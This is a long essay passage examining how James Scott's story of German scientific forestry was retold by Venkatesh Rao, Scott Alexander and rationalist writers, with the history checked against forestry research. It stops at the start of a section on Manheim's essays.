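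Beech also grew faster, so the cause is probably something that affects all forests. In a later review, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues attribute the faster growth to atmospheric deposition and climate change rather than forestry. A second crop could have suffered from poor soil and still outgrown the first, because growing conditions had improved so much. These effects are now hard to separate for trees planted in 1850 and felled in 1930.

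The claim that second-generation spruce generally declined is therefore disputed. The spruce did decline on some sites, particularly wet clay and worn-out land, but there is no good evidence that it declined across Germany or that 20 to 30 percent was a typical loss.

Scott's claim that uniform stands are vulnerable to storms and insects has held up better. A storm in January 2018 felled many spruces, and then three years of record drought weakened the ones still standing. Bark beetles multiplied in the fallen trees and spread to the weakened ones. Popkin reports that more than 300,000 hectares of German forest died, over 2.5 percent of the total. The stock of spruce fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, according to national forest inventory results cited in Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025). The article forecasts that stocks and supply will be half as large from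 2050.

Powers argued that pest outbreaks generally begin with trees under stress, not with monoculture as such. That is consistent with what happened two decades later, when a drought stressed spruce across the whole country. The stock of pine, which Germans have also planted in monocultures, rose slightly over the same ten years.

The spruces in Popkin's article died for a different reason than the one Scott gave for the second crop's decline, so their deaths don't prove him right about it. He described soil that slowly wore out and trees that grew less well than their predecessors. The spruces had seemed healthy, and beetles killed them in three weeks.

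### Waldsterben

The word *Waldsterben* ("forest death") became famous in the early 1980s, when West Germans feared that air pollution, especially acid rain, would kill their forests. They worried about silver fir and beech as well as planted spruce, and they blamed power stations and cars rather than foresters. Scott mistakenly thought the word was a name for failing plantations.

Forest scientists treat the two problems separately. Evans's review of the evidence on falling yields excluded cases that researchers had attributed to pollution or disease. Yields fall when a crop produces less wood than the one before it, and such a crop may be in no danger of dying. Still, the confusion is understandable, since researchers had offered air pollution as one explanation for the sick spruces in Saxony.

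The forests did not die in the 1980s either. Waldwissen's *Tree growth on the fast track*, an article about the same experimental plots that Pretzsch and colleagues used, contrasts the expected collapse with the faster growth that foresters measured. The later review by Pretzsch and colleagues notes that acid rain and ozone did affect growth in particular regions. But Scott used the name of a national catastrophe that never happened for a decline that may have been mostly local.

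### The villagers

Scott says that the new forests left peasants "deprived of all the grazing, food, raw materials, and medicines" that the old ones had offered. "All" is too strong, since Scott himself admits that people living nearby kept using the forests.

He also attributes the loss to ecology, since a dense spruce stand has little for a cow to eat. But in the nineteenth century, governments in the German states also bought out many customary rights to pasture, litter and firewood. Keeping a mixed forest would not by itself have saved the villagers' living, because they also needed the right to use it. Some of them could have lost their living before anyone planted a conifer.

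Some of the uses that villagers lost had been harming the forest. The Dresden study lists grazing and litter removal among the causes of degradation, and the FAO chapter includes the end of litter raking among the reasons European forests now grow faster. The foresters had a fair complaint, but households that depended on the litter still had to find bedding for their animals elsewhere. Scott is right that the new forestry hurt peasants, though he overstates how completely they lost the forest and leaves out most of the legal side.

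Historians have studied these conflicts closely since the 1970s. Hölzl's book *Umkämpfte Wälder* ("Contested Forests") examines the social impact of scientific forestry in Germany. He and Oosthoek describe European forestry as an Enlightenment project "to gain control over land and people" as well as to harness resources, and argue that it was part of building modern states. This is close to Scott's view and is a good reason to keep the parable as a model of what states wanted from forests, even though the wood shortage is in doubt and much of the spruce was planted a century later.

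It is less useful to someone who uses the story to show that a planner who pursues a single measure eventually does worse on that measure. That argument requires timber yields to have fallen, which depends on the soil and the spruce rather than the state's motives.

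## What did Venkatesh Rao's 2010 essay change?

The claim that the later spruce crops failed is the weakest part of Scott's history, but Rao stated it with complete confidence. *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010) covered German forestry in five sentences and concluded that the resulting catastrophes "were inevitable." The rest of the essay turned Scott's argument about states into a general account of how people reason badly, which later bloggers quoted more than the forestry.

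### The forest in five sentences

Rao keeps the state's interest in revenue, its measurement of whatever affected revenue, and the orderly stands of high-yielding trees. He also correctly calls the change "gradual."

Rao's essay leaves out the wood shortage, the poor state of many old forests, and the foresters' hope that spruce would restore them. Without these facts, the foresters' only reason for replanting seems to be that they couldn't measure the existing forests. The essay also leaves out the villagers.

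Rao also leaves out the success of the first rotation, and later contradicts it by writing, about imposed simplification in general, that "the imagined improvements are not realized." In Scott's account, the foresters did get their improvements for about eighty years. Rao's comparison of such schemes to killing the golden goose fits poorly for the same reason, since the goose's owner gains nothing by killing it, while the German treasuries got a great deal of wood.

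Rao never explains what the catastrophes were, beyond calling them "the problems of monoculture." He leaves out Scott's details about humus, roots, storms and beetles, as well as the nesting boxes and ant colonies with which foresters tried to repair the damage. Scott wrote only that monocultures are more fragile "as a rule." Rao's "inevitable" is a much stronger claim, and the pine monoculture in Swaziland, which mostly kept up its yields, counts against it.

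Lack of space doesn't explain why Rao's essay omits the early success of scientific forestry. In September 2010 Scott published a five-paragraph version in *About this Issue* in Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He left out the wood shortage and called the long-run consequences "catastrophic," but he included a sentence on nearly a century of steady yields at low cost. He also added a footnote: "In abbreviating, of course, I simplify as well." The blog post *one-sided world* had given an even shorter version in 2009 that still mentioned the healthy first generation. A century of good harvests would have been awkward in Rao's essay, which introduces the subject as a "recipe for failure."

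### The recipe

The recipe has seven steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. Look at something complex and confusing, such as the social life of an old city.
2. Fail to understand how it works.
3. Blame its irrationality for this, rather than your own limits.
4. Imagine an ideal version, starting from a blank slate.
5. Argue that the ideal is rational because it is simple and orderly.
6. Use authoritarian power to impose it, and demolish the old version if necessary.
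7. Watch it fail horribly.

Rao considers step 3 the big mistake. It describes some city planners well, and Rao thinks the pattern is perhaps clearest in urban planning, but it fits the foresters poorly. Nothing in Scott's account suggests that they thought the old forest was irrational. They wanted to know how much wood it held and worked hard to find out.

Scott puts more weight on what officials want. Just after the forestry section of *Seeing Like a State*, he writes that officials simplify partly because a human community is too complicated for bureaucratic formulas, but that simplification is "also a question of purpose." He says state agents have no interest in describing a whole society, "nor should they," just as a forester has no interest in describing a forest's ecology in detail. A forester could know what villagers did with leaves and bark and still leave those uses out of the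 tables.

Rao mentions the state's narrow, utilitarian interests but treats them as secondary. When a reader named Kay brought up governments that are themselves impossible to understand, Rao answered that the essay was about well-meaning rulers who misunderstand what they govern, whose failures people can reduce "by thinking better." He distinguished them from bureaucrats and special interests who understand what they govern well enough and run it for their own benefit. The German forests are a poor example of well-meaning failure, because the crown wanted timber revenue and got it partly at the villagers' expense.

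Scott gives four conditions for a full-scale disaster, including an authoritarian power and a society too weak to resist it. Rao's recipe keeps the authoritarian power but omits the weak society. Rao then drops the authoritarian power too, by calling the pattern "a basic failure mode for human thought" that can occur in any period and under any ideology.

Rao suggests that the mistake made in scientific forestry might also explain the fall of Rome. It would describe British rule in India too, if the British turned a flexible caste system into a rigid one, but Rao is unsure that they did. He finds the same mistake in companies, in software projects that engineers plan completely in advance, and in people who run their lives by twelve-step formulas. The corporate and personal cases interest him most.

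Rao's essay extended Scott's idea from governments to anyone who makes plans, which made it much easier for readers to use. But this broader version leaves out Scott's explanation of why some schemes kill people and most don't. Someone who reorganizes their own life around a bad formula can stop when it goes wrong, unlike the villagers whom the Tanzanian government forced to move.

Some readers doubted that the steps lead to failure. Heman (2012), in the discussion forum thread *A Big Idea Called Legibility*, liked the essay and copied out the whole recipe, but said the same steps could lead to success, because scientists also build simplified pictures of things they don't fully understand, then test them and keep the ones that work. On this view, a failed utopia might be just a failed experiment. Another reader in the thread complained that Rao gave very little support for very strong assertions.

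Heman's objection is good, because the recipe has no step for checking the plan. But checking was slow in forestry. German foresters did run experiments on their uniform stands, but they couldn't see how a second crop would grow until they had felled the first.

### Order and anxiety

Rao suspects that people seek legibility because order calms the anxiety that apparent chaos provokes. His evidence is an anecdote from Steven Johnson's book *Mind Wide Open*. Before a brain scan, Johnson suggested that the researcher start by showing him visual noise. The researcher explained that noise makes the brain search frantically for patterns, so they usually start with something like a checkerboard.

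Rao presents this as a conjecture, and the evidence doesn't support anything stronger. Brain activity during a search for patterns doesn't necessarily indicate anxiety, and one person's brain scan is poor evidence about governments. Scott's foresters did come to value neatness for its own sake. But according to Scott, their employers feared falling revenue and peasants stealing firewood, and both fears were reasonable.

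In an aside for technical readers, Rao compares complex realities to the digits of π, using two measures from information theory. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a stream of symbols is, so flips of a fair coin have more of it than flips of a loaded one. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. The digits of π look random if you count how often each one appears, but a short program can print as many of them as you like. Rao thinks an old city or a wild forest also looks like noise but has a simple order underneath, which the planner misses.

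This fits badly with Rao's belief that a controller has to be roughly as complex as the thing it controls. For that reason, Rao told Kay to expect the machinery that governs a complex reality to be full of exceptions and ugly hacks. Kay found the comparison with π convincing, and asked why, in that case, simple formulas wouldn't give good approximations. Rao didn't reply. If a short rule did generate the forest, a forester who found it could manage everything from an office, as the Germans hoped. Rao could have answered that finding such a rule by looking at trees would be very hard, like guessing a formula for π from a page of digits. But Rao gives no reason to think that forests or cities have a short description.

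### Time zones and meters

Rao concedes that the process "doesn't always lead to unmitigated disaster." Before time zones, every place kept its own time, which suited local people but would have made railroads, airlines and the Internet impossible. The metric system took power from local communities and caused injustices, but it made communication and long-distance trade easier. Rao writes that in such cases the reformers merely shifted the balance from local interests toward global ones.

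Rao still calls the formula dangerous, because the reformers never weigh the gains against the losses. They believe they have found the scientific answer and that it is best for everybody. This claim is more defensible than the recipe, because a planner can be careless about losses and still produce something useful. But it is hard to reconcile with step 7, or with catastrophes that were "inevitable."

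The time zones also lack step 6, at least in North America, where no authoritarian state had to impose them. The economist Donald Boudreaux pointed out in Cato Unbound that private railroads created standard time in the United States and Canada. By Scott's account, the forests were also a mixed case for most of a century, since the treasury gained while the villagers lost.

### The photographs

Rao opened the essay with pictures from Scott's book, used with Scott's permission, and wrote that "the picture above" illustrated scientific forestry in Germany. That picture almost certainly came from the forestry section of *Seeing Like a State*, which has only two photographs. Scott's captions describe one as a mixed temperate forest, partly managed and partly regenerating naturally, and the other as "one aisle of a managed poplar forest in Tuscany." The orderly trees are therefore almost certainly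 Italian poplars rather than German spruce.

The mistake hardly matters if the photograph is meant to show what a plantation looks like. But the dispute was about how the next crop grew, and a photograph of trees in rows can't show that.

The pictures also influenced what Rao meant by legibility. Rao insists that the word "is not a metaphor" and refers to what the eye can read, such as square fields or a planned city seen from the air. Scott was thinking at least as much of paperwork, such as the foresters' tables. The permanent surnames in the Philippines, one of Rao's favorite examples from the book, made people easier to find in a list without changing how they looked.

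Marcio Baraco, a reader who had lived in Brasília for more than ten years, objected to Rao's contrast between the "unlivable" city and lively São Paulo. He found Brasília pleasant and São Paulo suffocating. Visitors complain that nobody walks in Brasília's streets, but Baraco said they look only beside the cars and miss the people walking across the grass about five meters from the road. He thought Scott had done exactly what he criticized by imposing an abstract reading on a place he did not recognize. One resident's opinion can't settle whether a city works, but it shows that critics of planners can also misread a place from a distance.

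Rao's picture reached a policy audience when Snow (2021) used it in *The (il)logic of legibility*, a post on a London School of Economics blog. Snow placed it directly after a description of foresters planting "perfectly straight rows" and credited it to Rao's essay. The credit doesn't indicate that the picture came from Scott's book.

Snow also copied the recipe but shortened it, changing "authoritarian power" to "power" and dropping the last step, in which the utopia fails. The shortened version could describe almost any government reform. But Snow restored the high yields of the first generation and the century it took for problems to appear. Neither is in Rao's paragraph, so Snow must have had another source for the forestry.

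Snow worked at the Centre for Public Impact, which encourages governments to accept complexity. Snow applied the idea to the evaluation of government programs and to an Australian project that was trying to express fairness mathematically for use in AI systems, and concluded that governments try to impose legibility on systems that "by their nature, cannot be made legible." This is almost the reverse of the forestry story, in which the foresters largely succeeded in making the forest legible and damaged it by doing so.

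Snow also quotes Scott's statement that human communities are too complicated for bureaucratic formulas, but ends the quotation just before Scott adds that simplification is a question of purpose. As in Rao's essay, the problem appears to be that officials don't understand enough.

### The political argument over Scott

Other people who discussed Scott online around 2010 argued mainly about power. Much of the debate went back to a 1999 review by the economist Brad DeLong, which retold the forestry story. DeLong thought Scott had arrived at the conclusions of the Austrian economists, the free-market school that included Friedrich Hayek, and found it odd that Scott didn't acknowledge them.

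The political scientist Henry Farrell defended Scott, and DeLong reposted the defense in a series called "DeLong Smackdown." In *Seeing Like "Seeing Like a State"*, Farrell (2008) then admitted that he had probably been too lenient with Scott.

Scott's essay for Cato Unbound revived the argument. In reply, DeLong described the Roman Empire in the sixth century, when great landlords were hiring away the emperor's soldiers as thugs. Anoup, a tenant whose cattle had died, was legally free but called himself a "wretched slave" when he wrote to one landlord begging for mercy. The emperor knew too little about the countryside to protect people like him. DeLong concluded that local arrangements hidden from the state protect people only "sometimes."

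Farrell (2010), in *Scott versus Hayek*, attacked the free-market reading and wished that Scott had used his visit to a libertarian magazine to criticize markets. International grain traders sort a great variety of crops into two or three grades, which discards the local knowledge that Hayek praised markets for using. The economist Tyler Cowen answered that trade in standardized goods can pay for facilities that unusual goods also use, as when a port built for oil also handles strange toys.

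The technology writer Timothy B. Lee applied the forestry parable most directly. In *James Scott*, Lee (2010) promised to show what German forestry could teach about American copyright law and software patents. He argued in the magazine that film studios saw their customers as narrowly as the foresters saw trees. The studios used licenses to make manufacturers build DVD players that wouldn't skip commercials, because they made no money from viewers who skipped them. Lee compared free software, which anyone may study and change, to a natural forest, and proprietary software to a "production" forest.

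Lee's analogy is in some ways sounder than Rao's. It depends on the claim that foresters ignored some uses of the forest, which historians largely accept, and it would hold even if every later crop of spruce had grown perfectly.

The political theorist Jacob Levy wrote in to praise the book and described Scott's planners as almost the opposite of those in Rao's essay. When Scott's planners fail to understand a society, Levy said, they reshape it until they can, and they often succeed to a considerable extent.

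Nobody mentioned Rao's essay, then seven weeks old, when users of the community site MetaFilter discussed Scott's essay in a thread called *The Trouble With The View From Above* (2010). They posted links to DeLong, Farrell and an interview with Scott. Several made jokes about the Cato Institute, and an admirer of Scott complained of "lazy, thoughtless snark." Another user, who described helping people who had lost public benefits, told of a shelter applicant who had slept on the subway for two months. Officials wanted a photograph or a letter from a train conductor as proof.

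Anarchists were reading Scott too. *Legibility & Control* (Carson 2011), a paper for the Center for a Stateless Society, used the same passage from Scott's introduction that Rao had quoted, about making people easier to tax and conscript. This doesn't show that Carson borrowed from Rao, because Scott introduces the term "legibility" in that passage, and anyone writing about legibility would be likely to choose it.

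### Who read the essay

Rao's audience was small at first. His blog, Ribbonfarm, had about 3,300 feed subscribers in mid-2011. The essay eventually received 36 comments and 35 pingbacks (automatic notices that another site has linked to a post).

Some readers clearly got the idea from Rao rather than from the book. In *RhizoRhetoric and Legibility* (2014), an education blogger who had followed a commenter's link applied the concept to academic writing and misnamed the book's author "James C. Stewart." In September 2019, Devon Zuegel posted a complete copy of Rao's essay, *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility*, on a personal website, marked as a clipping.

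Rao and guest writers at Ribbonfarm kept applying the concept of legibility to things other than states. One post considers whether an online community lasts longer if newcomers can't easily see all of it. Much later, in a series in praise of mediocrity, Rao connected legibility with optimization. Rao argued that the best value of a quantity often lies at the end of its range, and that a person who pushes it there can stop thinking about it. For this reason, Rao called the drive to excellence a drive toward legibility. The argument resembles later warnings about optimizing a proxy, although Rao doesn't mention forests in it.

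At least one prominent rationalist read the 2010 essay early. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known on LessWrong, left a long comment in August 2011 about the Byzantine Empire, which had highly legible taxes and deliberately obscure diplomacy. The comment shows that Gwern knew the essay, but not that it changed Gwern's views.

A reader called Nico had already brought up AI in November 2010, complaining that researchers kept trying to build intelligent systems that humans could understand, when evolution-like search methods produced messy solutions that worked better. Nico also thought that neural networks had led nowhere. This turned out to be badly wrong, though the networks that later succeeded were as hard to understand as Nico would have predicted. Nico worried that legibility would keep AI from working. Nobody in the thread discussed what a working AI might do with a badly chosen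 goal, and Manheim didn't connect legibility with Goodhart's law on the same blog until 2016.

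## What did Scott Alexander's 2017 review change, and how did LessWrong take it up?

Alexander's review of Scott's book, published on Slate Star Codex on 16 March 2017, restored much of what Rao had cut from the forestry story, including the villagers, the pests and the exhausted soil. It still left out the profitable first crop. Without that detail, the spread of German forestry around the world seems hard to explain, and Alexander argues that it spread because states wanted control. Some rationalist writers then took up Scott's ideas about legibility without mentioning forests.

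### Two paragraphs about trees

Most of what Alexander says about the forests has some basis in *Seeing Like a State*, but the details are usually sharper than Scott's.

| Alexander | Scott |
|---|---|
| It happened in eighteenth-century Prussia | Foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed the methods from about 1765 to 1800, and applied them through much of the nineteenth century |
| Peasants had been cutting whatever trees happened to grow | Officials divided the crown's forests into plots and cut one a year |
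| "Enlightenment rationalists" had a better idea | Fiscal officials feared a wood shortage |
| They cleared all the forests | They cleared underbrush and reduced the number of species in most large forests, as far as was practicable |
| They planted identical copies of Norway spruce | They planted trees of the same age and often one species, either spruce or Scotch pine |
| The trees stood in an evenly spaced rectangular grid | The trees stood in straight rows |
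| Villages suffered an economic collapse | Peasants lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines |
| The plantations bred diseases and forest fires | They were vulnerable to insects, disease and storms |
| After a generation the spruces grew stunted and malnourished | The nutrient cycle broke down, and later generations produced 20 to 30 percent less wood |
| Everyone involved got promoted | No equivalent |
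| Scientific forestry spread across the world | It did, after a very successful first crop |

Some of this is harmless comic exaggeration. Spruces grown from seed aren't identical, but Scott himself called them "lookalike conscripts." The grid is partly right, since Cotta's chessboard arranged whole stands, though not the trees inside them. Scott's forestry section uses the word "grid" once, for the "administrative grid" of the foresters' techniques.

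Alexander makes a more serious change by having peasants cut trees at random, "like a chump," until cleverer people interfere. In James C. Scott's account, crown officials were already running these forests, and planned felling had done some of the damage. A reader of the review could easily conclude that planners had destroyed a peasant system that worked, when they were replacing an older official system that had worked badly.

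Scott calls the new forest a disaster for peasants, but he never says that village economies collapsed, as Alexander does. A few paragraphs later, Alexander uses almost the same words about resettled villages in East Africa, whose "economies collapsed," so his account of one case may have influenced the other. Alexander also says the German villagers lived partly on game. Scott lists hunting and trapping among the uses of the forest, but the state claimed the game for the crown and treated people who took it as poachers.

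Alexander added the claim that uniform planting caused fires. Scott mentions fire only as something that upset the foresters' plans. Alexander also leaves out Scott's claim that uniform stands blow down in storms, which is one of the better-supported parts of Scott's account.

The phrase "stunted and malnourished" fits the cause Scott gives, a failing supply of nutrients, but it fits the size of the effect less well. A stand that produces a quarter less wood than the one before it can still be large and salable.

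The promotions Alexander describes have no basis in Scott's forestry section, and the dates make them hard to believe. Plochmann estimated that the damage took about a century to show clearly, so the foresters who planted the first spruce died before anyone could have blamed them for the second crop. Any who were promoted were promoted while their trees were growing very well. Alexander introduces both the promotions and the spread of the method with "Yet for some reason." Scott writes that it was "little wonder" other countries copied the method, because the first crop made a great deal of money.

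### The rectangular grid

Alexander follows the forests with a paragraph each on cities, farms and African villages, all with the same structure. In each, people have an untidy arrangement that works. Rationalists come up with "a better idea," an evenly spaced rectangular grid. It fails, but for some reason the authorities carry on. The phrase about the grid appears six times in the first part of the review, once with an invitation to "say it with me."

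Alexander's repeated phrasing is a good running joke, and it is also a large part of his argument. James Scott had used forestry as a metaphor for how officials see things, and he promised to show the modern state applying "a similar lens" elsewhere. Alexander's phrasing turns this into a claim about results, in which each scheme fails and its planners prosper.

The results were very different, though. The German forests gave their owners what they wanted for about eighty years. Brasília, by Alexander's account, had room for 500,000 people but was half full twenty years after its construction, while almost a million lived in the suburbs around it. The city was disappointing, but people had chosen to live near it, whereas Soviet officials forced millions of peasants onto collective farms, and millions starved. A reader who reads these cases in a row, in the same comic rhythm, could easily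 take them for examples of one mistake.

Scott and Plochmann blamed the damage to the forests on the spruce litter, the removal of dead wood and the lack of other species. A forester could have avoided all three while still planting in a grid, which doesn't itself exhaust the soil. Several of Alexander's readers made a similar point about cities. The commenter Quixote pointed out that much of New York is a planned grid and works well because its blocks are short, its streets are narrow enough to cross and many of its apartments have shops underneath. Others brought up Philadelphia, which has a grid and whole blocks of identical houses, and Kyoto, whose grid copies that of an ancient Chinese capital.

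Alexander's more serious diagnosis is that high modernism was "an aesthetic taste masquerading as a scientific philosophy," and that most of its followers knew little of the relevant science. This fits the architect Le Corbusier rather well, who in Alexander's telling drew up a plan to demolish and rebuild Moscow, then relabeled it Paris when the Soviets declined. The diagnosis doesn't fit the foresters, who came to love neatness but had started with careful measurement.

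### From timber to control

After describing four failures, Alexander asks why officials celebrated such schemes and continued them after their failure was too obvious to ignore. He attributes this partly to a taste for tidiness and partly to a "deeper motive": the central state wanted a world it could easily monitor and control. In his account, the high modernists were the state's pawns, and their talk about the greater good was cover. He applies the same explanation to forestry, where an intact forest might be more productive than a grid of spruce but was harder to regulate or tax.

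This is mostly wrong about the forests. The crown owned the woods that Scott describes and made its money by selling the timber, so it didn't need to assess a tax on them. The plantations also produced more of what the crown sold. Alexander's "might be more productive" could still be true if you count the fodder, medicines and everything else the villagers took, but the treasury wasn't trying to maximize those.

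Scott says that foresters wanted a forest they could count and manipulate because an orderly forest gave a steady product and removed a major cause of fluctuating revenue. In Alexander's version, control becomes the purpose rather than a means of getting income. Their wording shows the change. Scott called the new forests "a resounding success" at growing a single commodity, while Alexander, perhaps echoing him by accident, calls the planners' schemes "resounding successes" at command and control.

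Scott also blamed commerce. In a note to a later chapter, which a reader called Art Vandelay copied into the comments, he wrote that the commercial market for wood had made a simplification possible and that the scientific forest compounded it. If buyers wanted uniform logs, a private landowner with no interest in governing anyone had the same reasons as the state to plant spruce.

Alexander's explanation works much better for farms and cities, where governments did accept poor results, or large costs, in exchange for control. In the sixth part of the review, he quotes Scott's statement that the Bolsheviks, "like the scientific foresters," set about redesigning an unruly environment with a few simple goals. For nearly sixty years, the collective farms let the state collect food and control the people who grew it, but they caused enormous waste and ecological damage. In nineteenth-century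 Paris, where rebels had repeatedly barricaded the narrow streets, the government rebuilt the city partly to break up the poor districts where the rebels lived.

By the end of that part, Alexander makes the milder claim that modernist cities and farms "may have started out as attempts to help citizens" and ended up helping the state tax and supervise them. This history, which doesn't mention forests, is more believable than the one in the opening, where the state wanted totalitarian schemes from the start.

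Alexander and Rao thus drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same book. Rao describes well-meaning but confused planners who could do better by thinking more carefully, which suggests making planners humbler. Alexander describes a state that knows what it wants and usually gets it. Better thinking would only help such a state get more, so his reading suggests making planners weaker instead. The German foresters are an awkward example for both readings, because they understood timber quite well and wanted money.

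### Alexander's doubts about the book

By the last part of the review, Alexander is much less confident in Scott's argument. He thinks Scott "basically admits to stacking the dice" against planning. He points out that people in the old organic cities died in their forties, many of them of cholera, because the cities had no sewers. Farm yields have multiplied, and scientific methods and rectangular fields probably contributed. Units of measurement that a local lord can't change are convenient, and "even modern timber farms seem pretty successful." Given all this, Alexander finds it hard to see what remains of Scott's case. He adds that growing up in Irvine, a thoroughly planned city in California, was lovely.

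Alexander comes closest to correcting the review's opening in his remark about timber farms, which is easy to miss. He gives no evidence for it, but it agrees with what Evans and Powers found about later rotations on most sites.

Alexander also reports all four of Scott's conditions for a disaster, including the weak civil society that Rao had left out, and then suggests another explanation. Western farmers could add improvements one at a time and see how each worked, whereas officials imposed the whole system on Tanzania at once. Going slowly helps only if the results of one step arrive before the next. That makes sense for crops that ripen every year, but it would not have saved the forests, where the change to spruce was slow anyway.

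James Scott's respect for metis appealed to Alexander as a psychiatrist, because patients know their own illnesses much as farmers know their own plots. Some doctors refuse to prescribe vital drugs until a patient gives up marijuana, then are surprised when the patient deteriorates, because the marijuana had been keeping the patient stable. Some patients become agitated on sedatives and can usually say so if asked. Alexander could imagine applying official guidelines in a clinic and doing as much harm as Le Corbusier with a city plan.

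But Alexander had believed this about patients before reading Scott, and he saw that as a problem. Someone with no prior view could tell a story about Tanzanian farmers who knew more than the colonial experts, or one about parents who refuse vaccines because they think vaccines cause autism, and Scott gives no rule for deciding which story applies. Even the advice against overhauling a whole society at once has an exception in the Meiji Restoration, Japan's rapid modernization after 1868, which Alexander calls wildly successful.

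Another objection concerns what metis covers. Farmers learn to farm by farming, but nobody learns to design a city by living in one, and cities take shape by some other process. Alexander suspected Scott of moving too quickly from "each farmer eventually figures out how to farm well" to the idea that a society's customs end up good. Alexander thought that competition between people can also ruin everything, and that Scott had not explained when to expect good customs and when to expect ruin. The villagers who helped wear out the German woods, for example, presumably had plenty of local knowledge.

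Alexander ended up unsure what general lesson the book taught. A commenter, cbv, found one near the end of the book, in four rules for planners: take small steps, favor steps that can be reversed, plan on surprises, and plan on people being inventive. The second rule is probably the most useful for forestry, because a forester who keeps some mixed woodland can go back to it even if the evidence takes eighty years to come in.

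### What rationalists made of the word "rationalism"

James Scott often used "rationalism" for the excesses of high modernism. Alexander deliberately kept the word, and asked at the end of the review what it meant for the rationalists around LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander thought the likeness was "more than semantic" because both they and the high modernists hoped that general skills and raw intelligence would work in fields they didn't know from experience. This made Alexander wary of rationalists offering self-help, where people have had centuries to build up metis.

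Alexander was more hopeful about the rationalists' work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), since no peasants had spent centuries developing a traditional version of that research for them to arrogantly displace. The review comes closest to AI here, but never mentions it.

The argument answers the charge of arrogance, but a field without metis can still be wrong, and it has no experienced critics to warn it. The foresters displaced plenty of local knowledge about the old woods, but nobody in 1800 knew from experience how a second crop of pure spruce would grow, because nobody had seen one. That question later mattered most for yields, and the foresters got it wrong on some sites.

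### The comments

The review drew 570 comments. In the first several hundred, nobody who knew forestry corrected the story about the trees, though readers corrected much else. Douglas Knight listed spelling mistakes. Two people pointed out that a census worker Alexander had described as murdered had probably killed himself and staged the death as a murder for the life insurance. The review no longer mentions the case. Fossegrimen explained that Western plowing suits cool places with steady rain but had badly eroded soils in hot places with seasonal rain.

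A commenter who had debated Scott in person, evidently the economist David Friedman, recalled a footnote in the book that was gratuitously rude about Friedrich Hayek. Art Vandelay looked it up and showed that Friedman had not remembered it precisely. Friedman also said in the thread that he had pointed Scott to it. So at least one commenter was checking passages in the book, but nobody checked the forest passage. A reader called daniel asked how far modern forestry continued the failed schemes of the past, but got no reply.

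A few readers connected the book with measurement and with AI. One compared judging job applicants by IQ to planting a single species at regular intervals, because both replace something complicated with one dimension. This is the thread's clearest use of the forests as a warning about a single measure. Another reader, andhishorse, used the machine learning term "overfitting" in a comment about crops that had grown well in a laboratory and failed in Tanzania. A model overfits when it learns the quirks of the data it has and then does badly on anything new.

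The comment closest to AI safety came from summerstay, who said that the biggest lesson of Yudkowsky's writing was that optimizing any simplified measure of what people want may end in disaster. The community's shorthand for this was "paperclips," after a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its goal is to make them. Summerstay used this lesson to argue that Yudkowsky's rationalists were the opposite of Le Corbusier. The comment, from March 2017, explicitly connects Scott's book with AI alignment, but it also suggests that ideas about AI influenced how the book was read, rather than the reverse, because summerstay already had the idea from Yudkowsky and recognized it in the review.

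Others worried about AI, but the reader c0rw1n thought states that wanted to see better should use unsupervised machine learning, which finds patterns in the data, instead of having a committee decide in advance what to measure.

### The two retellings meet

Alexander's review doesn't name Rao or Ribbonfarm. It quotes Scott's book at length. Its forestry paragraphs include the medicinal herbs and the failing soil, which Rao had left out, so Alexander must have taken at least those details from another source, most likely Scott's book. Alexander may well have known Rao's essay, but the review contains no evidence of it. Readers made the connection. In the comments, tylercolby called the review "the best introduction to Ribbonfarm that I've read."

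Two months later, on 16 May 2017, Peter McCluskey reviewed Scott's book on the Bayesian Investor Blog and was disappointed. McCluskey liked the early chapters, which give a fair account of why states and villagers were bound to clash over taxes and measures, but found the rest repetitive and one-sided. It included 250 pages of evidence that Soviet-style planning was destructive, which McCluskey thought was painfully obvious by the time Scott published.

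McCluskey also compared Scott on Tanzania with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Both thought that moving people into planned villages was a disaster, but Fukuyama gave it one paragraph and left the impression that Tanzania's efforts at legibility had done more good than harm, mainly because a common language helped people cooperate. The comparison shows how much a verdict on legibility depends on which policies an author selects. McCluskey never mentions the forests. The post ends by advising people to read Alexander's review and skip the book. Anyone who did so would have known the forestry story only in Alexander's version.

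*Legibility*, a set of LessWrong notes on Lou Keep's essay "Man as a Rationalist Animal," recommends Alexander's review for its concrete examples and Ribbonfarm for the shortest possible introduction. It quotes Rao's recipe in full, then quotes Alexander on the high modernists' taste for grids. By this point the two retellings had become parts of one explanation, although they differ on what drives the planners.

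Keep's essay, part of a series on the blog samzdat, adds the argument that legibility is a kind of language. Officials ignore objections made in any other language because they sound crazy, and they repeat the mistake because they believe they already know everything. Keep argues that people need studies and figures to argue with officials, and that those who can't produce them are usually the powerless, whom people in power won't understand even while crushing them.

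The LessWrong notes illustrate this with a new city plan. The planners see no loss of friendly neighborhoods to weigh against ten extra years of life expectancy, because the residents who complain about friendship "don't have any studies." The notes also warn against concluding that every top-down plan makes things worse, since some of the planning that made cities lonelier also made them less crowded and diseased.

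The German forests, which aren't in the notes, would have been a good example here. A table of timber volumes didn't record that villagers raked leaves for bedding. Still, a better translation of the villagers' complaint would not have persuaded the kind of official Guha described, who wanted to stamp out such practices.

The notes also simplify Alexander. They credit him with the point that legibility is mostly about making things conform to a certain aesthetic, but his review called that high modernism and described legibility as the state's deeper wish for control. In a comment under the post, its author went further and wrote that "a lot of people's rationality is legibility," describing this as a sort of shadow side. The idea had become a criticism that rationalists could make of themselves, as Alexander had begun to do, and it had little to do with taxation or forestry.

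The forestry paragraphs themselves spread mainly through copying. In 2024 someone linked to the review on the Effective Altruism Forum and reprinted its first and last parts, which put the story of the foresters and the remark about successful timber farms much closer together than in the original. The only comment was an automatically generated summary. It says that planned approaches have had major successes in some areas, and it lists forestry among the failed state projects that ignored local expertise.

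## How did the story become an example of Goodhart's law, and does it fit?

Manheim's June 2016 essay on Rao's blog first connected the forestry story with Goodhart's law, through the idea of legibility. Readers who knew both the story and the law could easily see the German foresters as having pursued one number too hard. But the story fits the law rather badly, because planting uniform spruce made the foresters' measurements of timber more accurate, and trees, unlike taxpayers, don't respond to being counted.

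### Manheim's essays

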